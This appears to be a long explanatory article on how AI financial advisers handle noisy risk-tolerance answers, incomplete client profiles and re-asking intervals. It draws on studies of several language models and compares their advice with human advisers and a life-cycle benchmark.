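With ρ at 0.47, lasting differences between people account for 47% of the variation in the US answers and noise for the other 53%.

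The adviser also has the client's age, income and other facts, and can use them to predict an answer, m. Let R² be the share of the variation in answers that these predictions explain. In the US panel, R² was 0.21. Noise is unrelated to a client's facts, so this 21% must be part of the 47% that reflects true attitudes. The other 26% reflects attitudes that the facts don't predict.

Suppose the client's answer differs from the prediction. The gap x − m is a mixture of real attitude and noise in the proportions 26 to 53, so the adviser should believe 26/79 of it. In symbols, the fraction is the covariance of t − m with x − m, divided by the variance of x − m:

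λ = (var(t) − var(m)) / (var(x) − var(m)) = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

The best estimate of the attitude is then

t̂ = m + λ(x − m)

The four statements can be numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a client's facts predict a 2 and she answers 3, the estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2), or 2.33. If an adviser's stock share rises by 25 percentage points per level, her answer should raise the recommendation about 8 points above what her facts predict, whereas an adviser that takes the answer at face value raises it by 25. When the facts have no predictive power, λ equals ρ, and the adviser shrinks every answer towards the average.

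To test whether real models respond too strongly to a client's answer, the researchers needed to estimate what each model would advise if the client's attitude were certain. They added a line to the prompt saying that answers to this question are very reliable, then fitted a simple formula to the resulting advice. Putting t̂ into that formula in place of the answer gives a benchmark swing. The actual swings were 2.4 times the benchmark for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and up to 3.3 times for Mistral Large 4. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly to the answer without the added line as with it. The two Claude models responded slightly less strongly without it, but the reduction was much smaller than the theory calls for.

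The claim of excess depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the two are unrelated.
- The noise is unrelated to the client's facts as well.
- Advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The retest correlation equals the answer's reliability.
- A model that reads "very reliable" advises as it would if it knew the attitude.

The fourth is doubtful for a two-year gap that included a crash. If some people's attitudes changed, 0.47 is too low and the models are less at fault. Bakshi and colleagues recalculated the excess for values above 0.47.

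| Assumed reliability | λ | Actual swing as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47, the two-year US retest | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57, the six-month retest | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68, the average for stated risk attitudes in the same laboratory study | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80, above any single question they know of | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

At 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark. The pooled estimate of 0.61 from Bagaïni and colleagues is close to the second row, so "about twice what it should be" seems fair for most of the models. Nobody can check the fifth assumption from outside. A model might have kept discounting the answer internally despite the added line, which would make the excess look too large. Or it might have treated the line as a request to give the answer more weight, which would make the excess look too small.

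### What steadies the advice

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four people in ten choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the models compensated for the lost information by relying more on age and moving everyone towards a middling portfolio. Among clients who had refused all financial risk, the average share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. With savings of $50,000, such a client would hold $11,000 in stocks instead of $2,000, and would lose about $4,100 instead of $740 in a repeat of 2008.

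A builder might instead ask more questions. The researchers tried this with the Basel and Berlin participants, adding each person's answers to three items on how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but advice to different people also became more alike by about the same proportion, so six of the seven models showed no detectable gain relative to the spread in advice between people. The extra questions mostly made the advice more cautious, lowering the average recommendation by 6 to 12 points.

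Asking the client about the change worked. For 200 of the US households, Bakshi and colleagues scripted a return visit at which the adviser could see the client's previous answer. In one version the client repeated that answer. In the other two she picked a neighbouring statement, and the adviser asked whether the difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. She replied either that she had misread the statements and her old answer still held, or that she had thought again and meant the change. A good adviser should keep the old answer if she misread the statements and use the new one if she meant the change.

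| | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Warning that the answer is noisy | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halves the figures in both columns because the model can't distinguish the two clients. Asking the question lets it distinguish them, and this worked for all seven models. For the 58 clients who had earlier answered that they would take no risk, the unwanted movement fell from 40 points to less than one. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the improvement comes from the information rather than the conversational form.

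This was a best case, since every scripted client gave a clear reply. The question offered uncertainty as an option, but no script chose it, and a real client who has never invested may well say she isn't sure. The researchers also gave the adviser the question to ask. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions with missing information and found that they often answer anyway, so a builder should not rely on the model to ask. Ordinary code can compare each new answer with the stored one and trigger the question when they differ.

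In its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, expects firms to look for contradictions in what a client tells them and to contact the client to resolve any that matter. It also prefers that firms ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk.

A new client has no earlier answer to compare. For her, the obvious remedy is several questions that measure the same attitude, with their answers averaged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions:

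reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging the answers to three questions, each as reliable as the US one, raises reliability from 0.47 to 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. This is because the attitude stays the same across questions, while the variance of the noise falls to a third if the three errors are independent. The answers also need less discounting. Of the gap between answer and prediction, 26 parts are still attitude but only about 18 are noise, so λ rises from 0.33 to about 0.60. The client whose facts predict a 2, and whose answers now average 3, gets an estimate of 2.6.

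Bakshi and colleagues did not test this. Their three money questions asked about particular products, whereas the formula requires repeated measurements of one attitude. The client's mood that day also affects every answer given in the same sitting, so 0.73 is optimistic. But Bagaïni and colleagues did find that measures with several items are considerably more reliable than single questions, and *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a six-month reliability of 0.85 for a score that combines all 39 measures from Basel and Berlin. Thirty-nine measures are too many for a client, but three or four well-matched questions add only a minute or two.

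If a builder still wants to discount the answer, ordinary code should calculate t̂ and pass it to the model, because the warning experiment shows the risk of letting the model do the discounting itself. The audit is also cheap to repeat. Its main part and checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, and any adviser with returning clients has the pairs of answers the audit needs.

### How often to ask again

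Clients' answers go out of date, so an adviser with continuing clients has to ask again. ESMA says the firm must decide what to update and how often, and names retirement as an event that might prompt an update. In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) built a mathematical model of that decision for a robo-adviser that manages a client's portfolio.

In their model, the client's true aversion to risk changes with age and the economy, which the adviser can follow without her help. It also jumps now and then for personal reasons that the adviser learns about only by asking. Asking rarely therefore leaves it with stale answers. But the client's answers are biased by recent markets:

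stated aversion = true aversion × exp(−β × s)

Here s is the average monthly amount by which stock returns have beaten expectations since the last interview, and β is how strongly the client reacts to it. With β at 4, if returns fall 3 percentage points short of expectations in each of three months, she sounds 13% more averse to risk than she is. Over a longer gap, good and bad months cancel out and s is usually closer to zero, so asking often produces more biased answers.

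Capponi and colleagues prove that when both problems are present, a single interval between questions minimizes their approximate measure of the adviser's error. With their illustrative values (a β of 4, yearly stock volatility of 20% and a 5% chance each month of a personal change), their approximate formula puts the average error in the client's estimated risk tolerance at 18% if the adviser asks every month, 12% if it asks every four months, and 18% if it asks once a year. The best interval is longer when the client reacts more strongly to markets or the market is more volatile, and shorter when the client's life changes more often. A client with no market bias should answer as often as possible.

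The four-month figure depends on values chosen for illustration, and the researchers did not test the model on clients, so it is not a recommendation. The model also uses only the client's latest answer. An adviser that averages a client's past answers, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest for returning clients, removes some random noise each time it asks, which makes frequent questions less harmful than the model implies.

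The model explains why an adviser would limit how often clients can change their risk scores, which might otherwise look unhelpful. Capponi and colleagues quote Wealthfront's rule, which allows one change a month and suggests that clients who attempt more than three in a year try another manager. They also expect the bias to be worse when clients choose when to get in touch, because they are more likely to do so after extreme returns. A chatbot is always available, so many clients will use it to revise their risk tolerance in the middle of a crash. When they do, it should ask the clarifying question instead of quietly overwriting the profile.

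### Correction or override

Discounting the nurse's answer brings the advice closer to what she wants if she picked the wrong statement, but overrides her if she meant it. Bakshi and colleagues point out that one answer isn't enough to tell which has happened, and that it is up to the client to say how much risk she is willing to take.

The objection to discounting is stronger than it first looks, because m comes from other people. If a 30-year-old with steady pay really does want no stocks, an adviser that applies the formula to each answer separately will pull hers towards what similar people say, however often she repeats it. The formula minimizes the average error across all clients, but it makes the estimate less accurate for her. Averaging her own answers first works better for her. As she gives more answers, the noise in their average shrinks and λ approaches 1, so other people's answers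 have less and less effect on the estimate.

Economists have long argued about a more ambitious version of this idea, which treats departures from rational choice as mistakes and tries to work out what a person would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification and object that it pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Discounting for noise makes a weaker assumption, that the client has a steady attitude around which their answers scatter. But a client who has never owned a stock may not yet have a steady attitude for t̂ to estimate.

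*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well they reason. Advisers often see conflicting attitudes. One of ESMA's examples is a client with a cautious risk profile and ambitious investment goals. An adviser can tell her that she is unlikely to reach those goals at that level of risk, and ask whether she would rather take more risk or lower her goals. Asking this doesn't require a theory of what a wiser version of her would want.

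How far an AI adviser should go beyond asking clients what they want depends on one's view of paternalism. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) distinguishes people who would use mandates and bans, those who would use only nudges such as warnings and defaults, and those who oppose both. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI "choice engines" can preserve autonomy while helping people overcome their biases. When a client answers a question about risk, this could mean showing her the recommendation based on her answer alongside one that gives her answer less weight, explaining why they differ, and letting her choose. The hidden warning that moved cautious clients from 4% to 22% in stocks did not give them this choice.

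Taking every answer at face value isn't safe either. Ross and Lo (2026) note in *One Size Fits None* that advice that faithfully follows a stated preference can still be unsuitable, as a portfolio of stocks would be for the calm house buyer. When a client asks for less risk than she could bear, an adviser should not recommend more without telling her so and getting her agreement.

Capponi and colleagues consider a client who wants fewer stocks in a recession, just when an adviser would be strongly tempted to recommend more. Their model assumes that stocks have a higher expected return in recessions, 13.7% a year against 8.1% in good times. They simulated ten years for a client who normally holds 60% in stocks. The average total return was 74% if she cut that share to 42% in every recession, 88% if she kept it at 60%, and 104% if she raised it to 78%. In the worst 1% of outcomes, she lost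 about 12% or more with either of the first two strategies and slightly more with the third. They suggest a middle course of encouraging the client to stay at 60%, showing her figures like these, and leaving the decision to her. This is sensible advice for someone whose pay is secure, but not for a client who loses her job in the same recession, because her capacity for risk has fallen along with her willingness.

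## Making the model use the whole profile

Even an accurate profile that the client has confirmed may have little effect on the advice. When the nurse asks which fund to buy, the model should take into account her car, her student loan and her lack of other savings, but a language model is not guaranteed to use all three.

### How the profile reaches the model

The simplest method is to paste the profile into the prompt above the user's question. The model generates its answer from all of that text, but nothing forces the debt figure to affect the percentage it recommends. Articles about investing often pair the words "aggressive investor" with a high stock share, so the model can recommend a high share based on that phrase alone, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. To account for the car, the model has to subtract $7,000 from $12,000, recognize that 18 months is a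 short time, and treat the $7,000 differently from the remaining $5,000.

A product that stores months of chats usually can't fit all of them into a prompt, so it searches for the entries closest in meaning to the user's question. A search for "Which index fund is cheapest?" may return an old remark about fees and miss the entry about the car. Dates, debts and emergency savings should therefore go into every prompt.

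A calculation tool can do some of the model's work. Ordinary code sets aside $7,000 for the car and returns the amount the nurse could invest. This fails if the model never calls the tool, which can easily happen. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo gave models a web search tool. The models used it for none of the clients when the prompt merely offered it, for 0.7% when the prompt encouraged its use, and for 99.9% when the prompt required it. It is safer to run the calculation every time and give the model the result.

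### Advice that depends on one answer

Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for advice that appears to respond to a whole profile but depends on one or two prominent facts. They looked for it in GPT-4o and three sizes of a newer model, GPT-5.4.

Ross and Lo generated 1,000 fictional clients, aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and debts of up to about $2 million. The profiles also covered savings, dependents, investing experience, four levels of risk tolerance and four investment timelines. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained its choices. The sampling method covered the full range of each characteristic and kept the characteristics almost unrelated, so a 70-year-old was about as likely as a 30-year-old to be rich. Ross and Lo could therefore compare clients to estimate how each fact affected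 the allocations, without removing any facts from the profiles.

The researchers then fitted a simple proxy model that predicts the advice from the client's facts. For each type of asset they chose between a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a form of linear regression, depending on which predicted better for clients it had not seen. The proxy gives each fact a share s of the total predictive weight, and the concentration of the advice is

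concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The concentration is 0.25 when four facts are equally important and 1 when a single fact is decisive. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's stock allocations, and the proxy explained 88% of the variation in the advice. Someone who knew only the client's stated risk tolerance could have predicted most of what GPT-4o would recommend.

| Weight on risk tolerance | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
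|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The newer models spread weight across more of the profile, though risk tolerance was still the biggest factor for both stocks and bonds. Other facts outweighed it where they pointed directly to a product. Having an education goal was the biggest factor for tax-advantaged accounts, because the menu included a college savings plan, and GPT-5.4 based cash holdings mainly on the client's liquid assets. Debt was not the biggest factor for any type of asset, perhaps partly because all 20 products were investments or savings accounts, so a model could not recommend repaying a loan.

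Searching the web made portfolios more diversified but also more alike. Ross and Lo measured the overlap between two clients' portfolios on a scale from 0 to 1. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the smaller share in each fund adds up to 0.8 and the larger to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. With search, the average overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Nano, while GPT-4o's did not change. The increases are unsurprising, because the prompt told the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for every client.

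The explanations don't reveal this. Ross and Lo had two other companies' models compare GPT-5.4's explanations with and without search. The judges rated the search version more relevant to the client in 37% of comparisons and the other version in about 3%, with the rest tied. Search therefore made the explanations seem more personal even though the portfolios became less personalized, and a builder who read only the explanations would draw the wrong conclusion.

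About a quarter of the fictional clients had a timeline of one to five years, and many of them should hold few stocks or none, however much risk they tolerate. Nobody can say exactly how much weight each factor deserves, but an adviser that accounted for this would give the timeline far more weight than GPT-4o did. One could argue that risk tolerance should still dominate, since the stock share in Merton's formula depends heavily on the client's aversion to risk. Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles, also found that risk tolerance dominated and considered this broadly appropriate.

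Suppose an electrician and a chef are both 35, have $40,000 and describe themselves as moderately aggressive investors. The electrician has no debts and is saving for retirement in 30 years. The chef owes $18,000 on a credit card at 22% and needs $20,000 for a house deposit in two years. An adviser that considers only risk tolerance might put 75% of each client's money, or $30,000, into stocks. If stocks then fell 37%, as US stocks did in 2008, each client would lose $11,100 and have $28,900 left, assuming the rest held its value. The electrician would have decades to recover, but the chef needs $38,000 for the card and the deposit and would be $9,100 short, even before card interest of nearly $4,000 a year. The chef should instead repay the card, put the deposit in a savings account and keep the last $2,000 for emergencies, which leaves nothing for stocks.

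Newer models seem to handle the horizon better than the debt. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) audits GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 by having each choose among three portfolios for 1,000 fictional clients, five times per client. Risk tolerance and time horizon influenced all three models the most. However, the profiles did not mention debts and the safest portfolio held 30% in stocks, so no model could have given the chef suitable advice. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* tests leading models on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The models did not account for the household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them. Their explanations mentioned local conditions, but the advice was nearly the same everywhere and depended more on the model than on the country.

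### What human advisers do with the same facts

People do take a client's debt into account when recommending investments. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2015 study in which 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public recommended how much of a fictional client's retirement money should go into risky assets. Each participant advised five clients and was given 14 facts about each. Both groups recommended more risk for clients with higher income, more wealth or less debt, and less for clients who were older, more risk-averse or new to the stock market. The professionals adjusted more than the public did for age and risk tolerance.

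Human advisers who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to clients. Rumpf and colleagues cite a study of Canadian portfolios by Foerster and colleagues, in which the adviser's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation as all the client's characteristics together. A human adviser's client is therefore exposed to the adviser's risk preferences, much as a chatbot user is exposed to the model's.

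*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's College London, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI and professional advisers. Researchers asked 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs to choose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall distribution of their recommendations. That match doesn't establish that the set-up chose suitable portfolios for individual clients, because a model could recommend each portfolio as often as the professionals did but to the wrong clients.

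*Financial advice behavior*, an earlier draft by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), describes the human advisers in more detail. They worked in private banking in Western Europe and completed the survey in late 2019 and early 2020. Their recommendations were about as strongly related to the client's age (a correlation of −0.41) as to how much risk they thought the client was willing to take (0.40). These figures aren't on the same scale as Ross and Lo's weights, but they suggest that the advisers did not rely on a single fact.

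King's College London leads with the finding that relying on AI advice could leave an investor who starts with £100,000 as much as £42,000 worse off after 20 years. This compares the projected results of the average human recommendation (£230,700, or about 4.3% a year) and the most cautious AI set-up (£189,100, or about 3.2% a year). The projections leave out the adviser's fee. A 1% annual fee would reduce the human result to about £190,300 and the difference from £41,600 to £1,200. With a fee above 1.03%, even the most cautious AI set-up would leave the investor with more money than the average human recommendation.

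The claim that caution brings little extra safety also depends on assumptions. In the draft, Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculate that moving one step down the seven portfolios lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year and barely changes volatility over ten years. This may matter to a wealthy client investing for 20 years, but it does not help the chef decide where to keep a deposit for two years.

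### What fills the gaps in a thin profile

When a profile has little information, the model fills the gaps with its own assumptions. *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, the source of the default ratings mentioned earlier, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each answer a Charles Schwab questionnaire 100 times as an individual investor. Only seven of the 300 sets of answers gave an investment period of five years or less. These models date from 2024 and were playing an investor instead of advising one, but the result suggests that an AI adviser may treat money as long-term when the profile doesn't include the date the user will need it.

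The models also drew broad conclusions from a single fact. Their risk scores averaged about 20 to 25 by default, 9 to 11 when the prompt described the investor as risk-averse, and 5 to 10 when it said only that the investor had no experience. Each model scored the novice below the risk-averse investor. Two of the five risk questions are about knowledge and past holdings, which explains part of the drop, but the answers about willingness to take risk changed too. If the nurse's profile recorded her inexperience but left her risk tolerance blank, a model might treat her as risk-averse, even though she said she would probably hold on after a 30% fall.

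In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues compared 1,272 people's ratings of stocks, bonds and cash with those of 1,350 AI-generated respondents. By default, the AI answers over-represented the preferences of young people with high incomes. The bias disappeared when the prompts included demographic details, so filling in the user's profile is part of the remedy.

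Thin profiles can also affect which investments the model picks. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann sent 270 requests to ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini. Each request gave the investor's age, a sum of $10,000 and a phrase about willingness to take risk, and asked for named investments with their ticker symbols. Compared with a global stock fund, the recommended portfolios put more into US companies, concentrated more on particular industries, followed recent trends more closely, held more actively managed assets and cost more. Prompts designed to reduce these biases only partly worked. Asking for ticker symbols probably encouraged the models to name individual companies, although plenty of real users ask the same way.

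The models in that study are old, but Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) found similar patterns in newer ones when they collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs for *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their portfolios were undiversified and favored large companies whose shares had recently risen. Media attention was the main influence on which stocks the models chose. The portfolios did not earn statistically significant extra returns to compensate for the added risk.

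The portfolios in *One Size Fits None* were better diversified, with a spread equivalent to five or six equal holdings, many of them funds. This is probably because the models had to choose from a fixed menu that included broad index funds. A builder can limit an adviser to a similar menu, since few people saving for a car or retirement need an adviser that can recommend any company in the news.

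### Copying past choices or serving preferences

An AI adviser can also learn from a returning client's past behavior. But a client who keeps buying investments that rose last week may be acting on impulse, and an adviser that learns to predict the next purchase will recommend the same mistake. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that scores a model separately on how well it predicts the user's choice and how well it serves the preferences behind that choice.

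Ten participants filled in a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk. They then made simulated purchases from ten large US stocks, using market data from August and September 2025. The researchers turned each person's answers and 23 decisions into a conversation with an adviser. At each step, the model had to rank the ten stocks for that person.

To estimate the underlying preferences, Wang and colleagues gave each stock a score based on the previous seven days:

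score = average return − a × variance − b × largest fall

They put the three measures on a common scale and found the values of a and b that made the person's actual purchases most probable. Suppose one stock has a return of 1.0, a variance of 1.5 and a largest fall of 1.0 on that scale, and a steadier one has 0.2, −0.5 and −0.5. If a person's a and b are both 0.2, the first stock scores 0.5 and the second 0.4. If both are 0.5, the scores are −0.25 and 0.7, so the more cautious person should prefer the steadier stock.

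| Model | Match with inferred preferences | User's actual choice ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% |

XuanYuan3, a version of Llama trained further on financial text, was the best at predicting purchases but among the worst at matching the inferred preferences. Both XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5 matched those preferences less well when given the record of earlier conversations. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 improved with the record, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 changed little. A longer record of the client's behavior can therefore make the advice worse, so a builder should test the adviser with and without it.

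The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look. The prompts included advice from three simulated advisers, one of which ranked stocks by the same score the test uses, so a model could do well by copying it. The score also relies on a week of returns, which is a poor guide to a long-term investment. Llama 3.3's rankings agreed almost as closely with a ranking by recent gains (0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1) as with the inferred preferences (0.74), and only weakly with a ranking by risk (0.17). And because a and b come from the same purchases that the test treats as unreliable, a person who bought impulsively throughout would seem to prefer risk. Participants rated the descriptions of their inferred preferences 7.8 out of 9 for accuracy on average, which is encouraging, but there were only ten participants.

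### Testing one field at a time

A builder can test whether an adviser uses the whole profile by changing one field at a time and checking whether the advice moves in the right direction. This takes far fewer requests than fitting a proxy model, and the builder doesn't have to decide how much weight each fact deserves. Most people can agree that a nearer deadline should mean less money in stocks, even if they disagree on how much less.

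The tester should write down the expected changes before running the test, because a fluent explanation can make almost any result look reasonable afterwards. Suppose the starting profile is the electrician's, with steady pay and six months of emergency savings held separately.

| Field | Changed to | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Date the money is needed | 18 months from now | Little or nothing in stocks |
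| Debt | $18,000 on a credit card at 22% | Repayment first, fewer dollars in stocks |
| Emergency savings | None | More in cash, less in stocks |
| Pay | Commission that falls when markets do | Lower stock share |
| Risk tolerance | Low | Lower stock share |
| Amount saved | $400,000 | Lower stock share under the life-cycle model |
| Name | Any other name | No change |

The row for the amount saved shows why the tester has to choose a standard in advance. In the life-cycle model, a saver with more money relative to future pay should hold a smaller share of it in stocks. But the German advisers recommended more risk to wealthier clients, so an AI that raised the stock share as savings grew would meet the advisers' standard and fail the life-cycle model's.

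The adviser must be free to recommend repaying a debt or not investing at all. Otherwise, the test can't detect the most important changes. The tester should send each version to the model at least five times and count a change only if it is clearly larger than the variation between repeats. The tester should record dollars as well as percentages, because repaying the card leaves less money to invest. Several starting profiles are needed because if a client already has only 5% in stocks, that share can't fall much. Testing four profiles, each unchanged and then with each of the seven changes in the table, takes 160 requests at five repeats per version.

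Some faults appear only with certain combinations of profile details. An adviser may correctly recommend shorter-term investments to moderate-risk clients with a near deadline, but let a high risk tolerance override that deadline. The tester should therefore repeat the date and debt changes with risk tolerance set to its highest level, where the changes should have the same effects.

If a field fails, the builder can add an instruction to consider it and run the test again. For dates and debts, using code to do the calculations before the model gives advice is more reliable. In the chef's case, the code would set aside $18,000 for the card and $20,000 for the deposit, then add to the prompt that only $2,000 is left and that the chef has no emergency savings elsewhere. Even a model that based its advice only on risk tolerance could then put no more than $2,000 at risk.

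## Comparing the advice that different users get

The tests described so far mostly start from a complete profile, but people who ask a chatbot about money usually type a few sentences and leave out most of their circumstances. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults on the survey platform Prolific to write their own requests for financial advice, had GPT-5.2 answer them, and simulated the lives of people who followed the advice.

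Each respondent described their situation and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept the 952 sets of prompts that passed their checks. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. GPT-5.2 filled some of the gaps with standard advice. Only 6% of respondents mentioned needing ready cash, but GPT-5.2 brought it up in 84% of its answers, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

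### How the simulation works

The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each simulated year has five steps.

1. The simulation takes the person's age, job, income and savings. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved.
2. It picks at random the prompts of a respondent with similar age, income and employment status, and swaps in the simulated person's figures. Here the respondent was a 25-year-old who struggled to spend money and wanted to enjoy life more.
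3. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer. It suggested an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15–25% of pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollars by fixed rules. The result was $44,378 to spend, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safe savings.
5. The simulation draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and the next year begins from there.

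The conversion in step 4 can be ambiguous. For example, the figure of $5,400 does not appear in GPT-5.2's answer. It could be the amount needed to bring the emergency fund to four and a half months' income, or a year of transfers to the fun account, which is money intended for spending. The two sums differ by only $4, but on the second reading the user should be saving 20% of take-home pay rather than 29%. The main results don't seem to depend on this step, since they were similar when the researchers had GPT-5.2 give the dollar amounts itself. They were also similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the later GPT-5.6 Terra.

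The simulated users follow every recommendation every year, so the results describe the advice and not what real users would do with it. The model gives its advice without follow-up questions or any record of the previous year, and the next year's prompts usually come from a different respondent.

### The life-cycle benchmark

For comparison, Choukhmane and colleagues worked out what the same people, with the same luck, should do according to a life-cycle model. The model picks the spending, saving and stock share that maximize the expected value of

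lifetime satisfaction = sum over all years of βᵗ × cₜ^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where cₜ is spending in year t, years after death count for nothing, and γ is aversion to risk, as in Merton's formula. With γ at 5, an extra dollar is worth 32 times as much in a year when the person spends $30,000 as in a year when they spend $60,000, so a good plan moves money from rich years to lean ones. β measures patience. A β of 0.97 means that satisfaction a year from now counts for 3% less than satisfaction today.

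The safe account earns 2% a year after inflation, and stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average. Nobody in the model can borrow, so nobody has debts, even though "debt" was one of the most common words in the prompts. The conversion rules also count loan repayments as ordinary spending. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.2 gave good advice to someone like the chef with the credit card.

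### What the advice improves

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average stock share was around 30%. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial savings. Nearly all the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 came to own stocks, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by 30. Their stock shares were up to 40 percentage points higher than the respondents', with most of the stock money in diversified funds. Many also held some individual stocks, crypto or gold by retirement, but each averaged only 2–3% of the savings of those who held it.

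Part of the improvement comes from assuming that the simulated people have no debts and never skip a year of saving. Choukhmane and colleagues also applied each answer, for just one year, to the finances of the respondent who had asked for it. This raised stock ownership by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average stock share by about 5. These increases are smaller than those in the simulation, but they are a better guide to what a chatbot could do for a current user in the near term.

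Even over a lifetime, the advice gave young people much less in stocks than the life-cycle model did.

| Age (employed people) | Average stock share, GPT-5.2's advice | Average stock share, life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% |

The low figure for people in their twenties comes largely from advice to build an emergency fund before investing. That advice seems defensible, because a 24-year-old may lose her job in the same month that her stocks fall. The model leaves out this risk by treating pay as unrelated to the stock market.

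### Where it falls short

The advice had people spend too little after losing a job. Simulated people in their forties who were out of work had nearly $490,000 saved on average, but the advice had them spend about $21,500 a year, slightly less than their unemployment benefits. Employed people of the same age spent $53,900. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss because savings cover the lost income. The difference may be because simulated people who lose their jobs get prompts written by unemployed respondents, who may well have written as people with no savings to fall back on.

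GPT-5.2 was also too cautious about spending in retirement. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule for making savings last. Under the simulation's assumptions, a portfolio with half in stocks earns about 4.1% a year on average after inflation and tax, so a retiree who follows the rule will typically leave most of her savings unspent. To make the life-cycle model save as much as GPT-5.2 recommended, the researchers had to set the discount factor β at 1.034, which describes someone who cares more about next year than about this one. They suggest that GPT-5.2's recommendations may be high to compensate for people usually saving less than they are told to. Wanting to leave money to children would also explain the high recommendations, but respondents rarely mentioned that.

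The advice included almost no rebalancing. If a market fall took someone's stock share from 60% to 51%, the advice typically left it there, apparently because GPT-5.2 recommended where to put new savings and offered little guidance on moving existing savings. Real households undo about half of such changes, according to investor research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite.

### What a structured prompt changed

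"Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan. To see how much this matters, the researchers wrote a structured prompt that gave the person's age, job, income and balances in full. This prompt brought the advice closer to the life-cycle model on saving and spending, but not on rebalancing.

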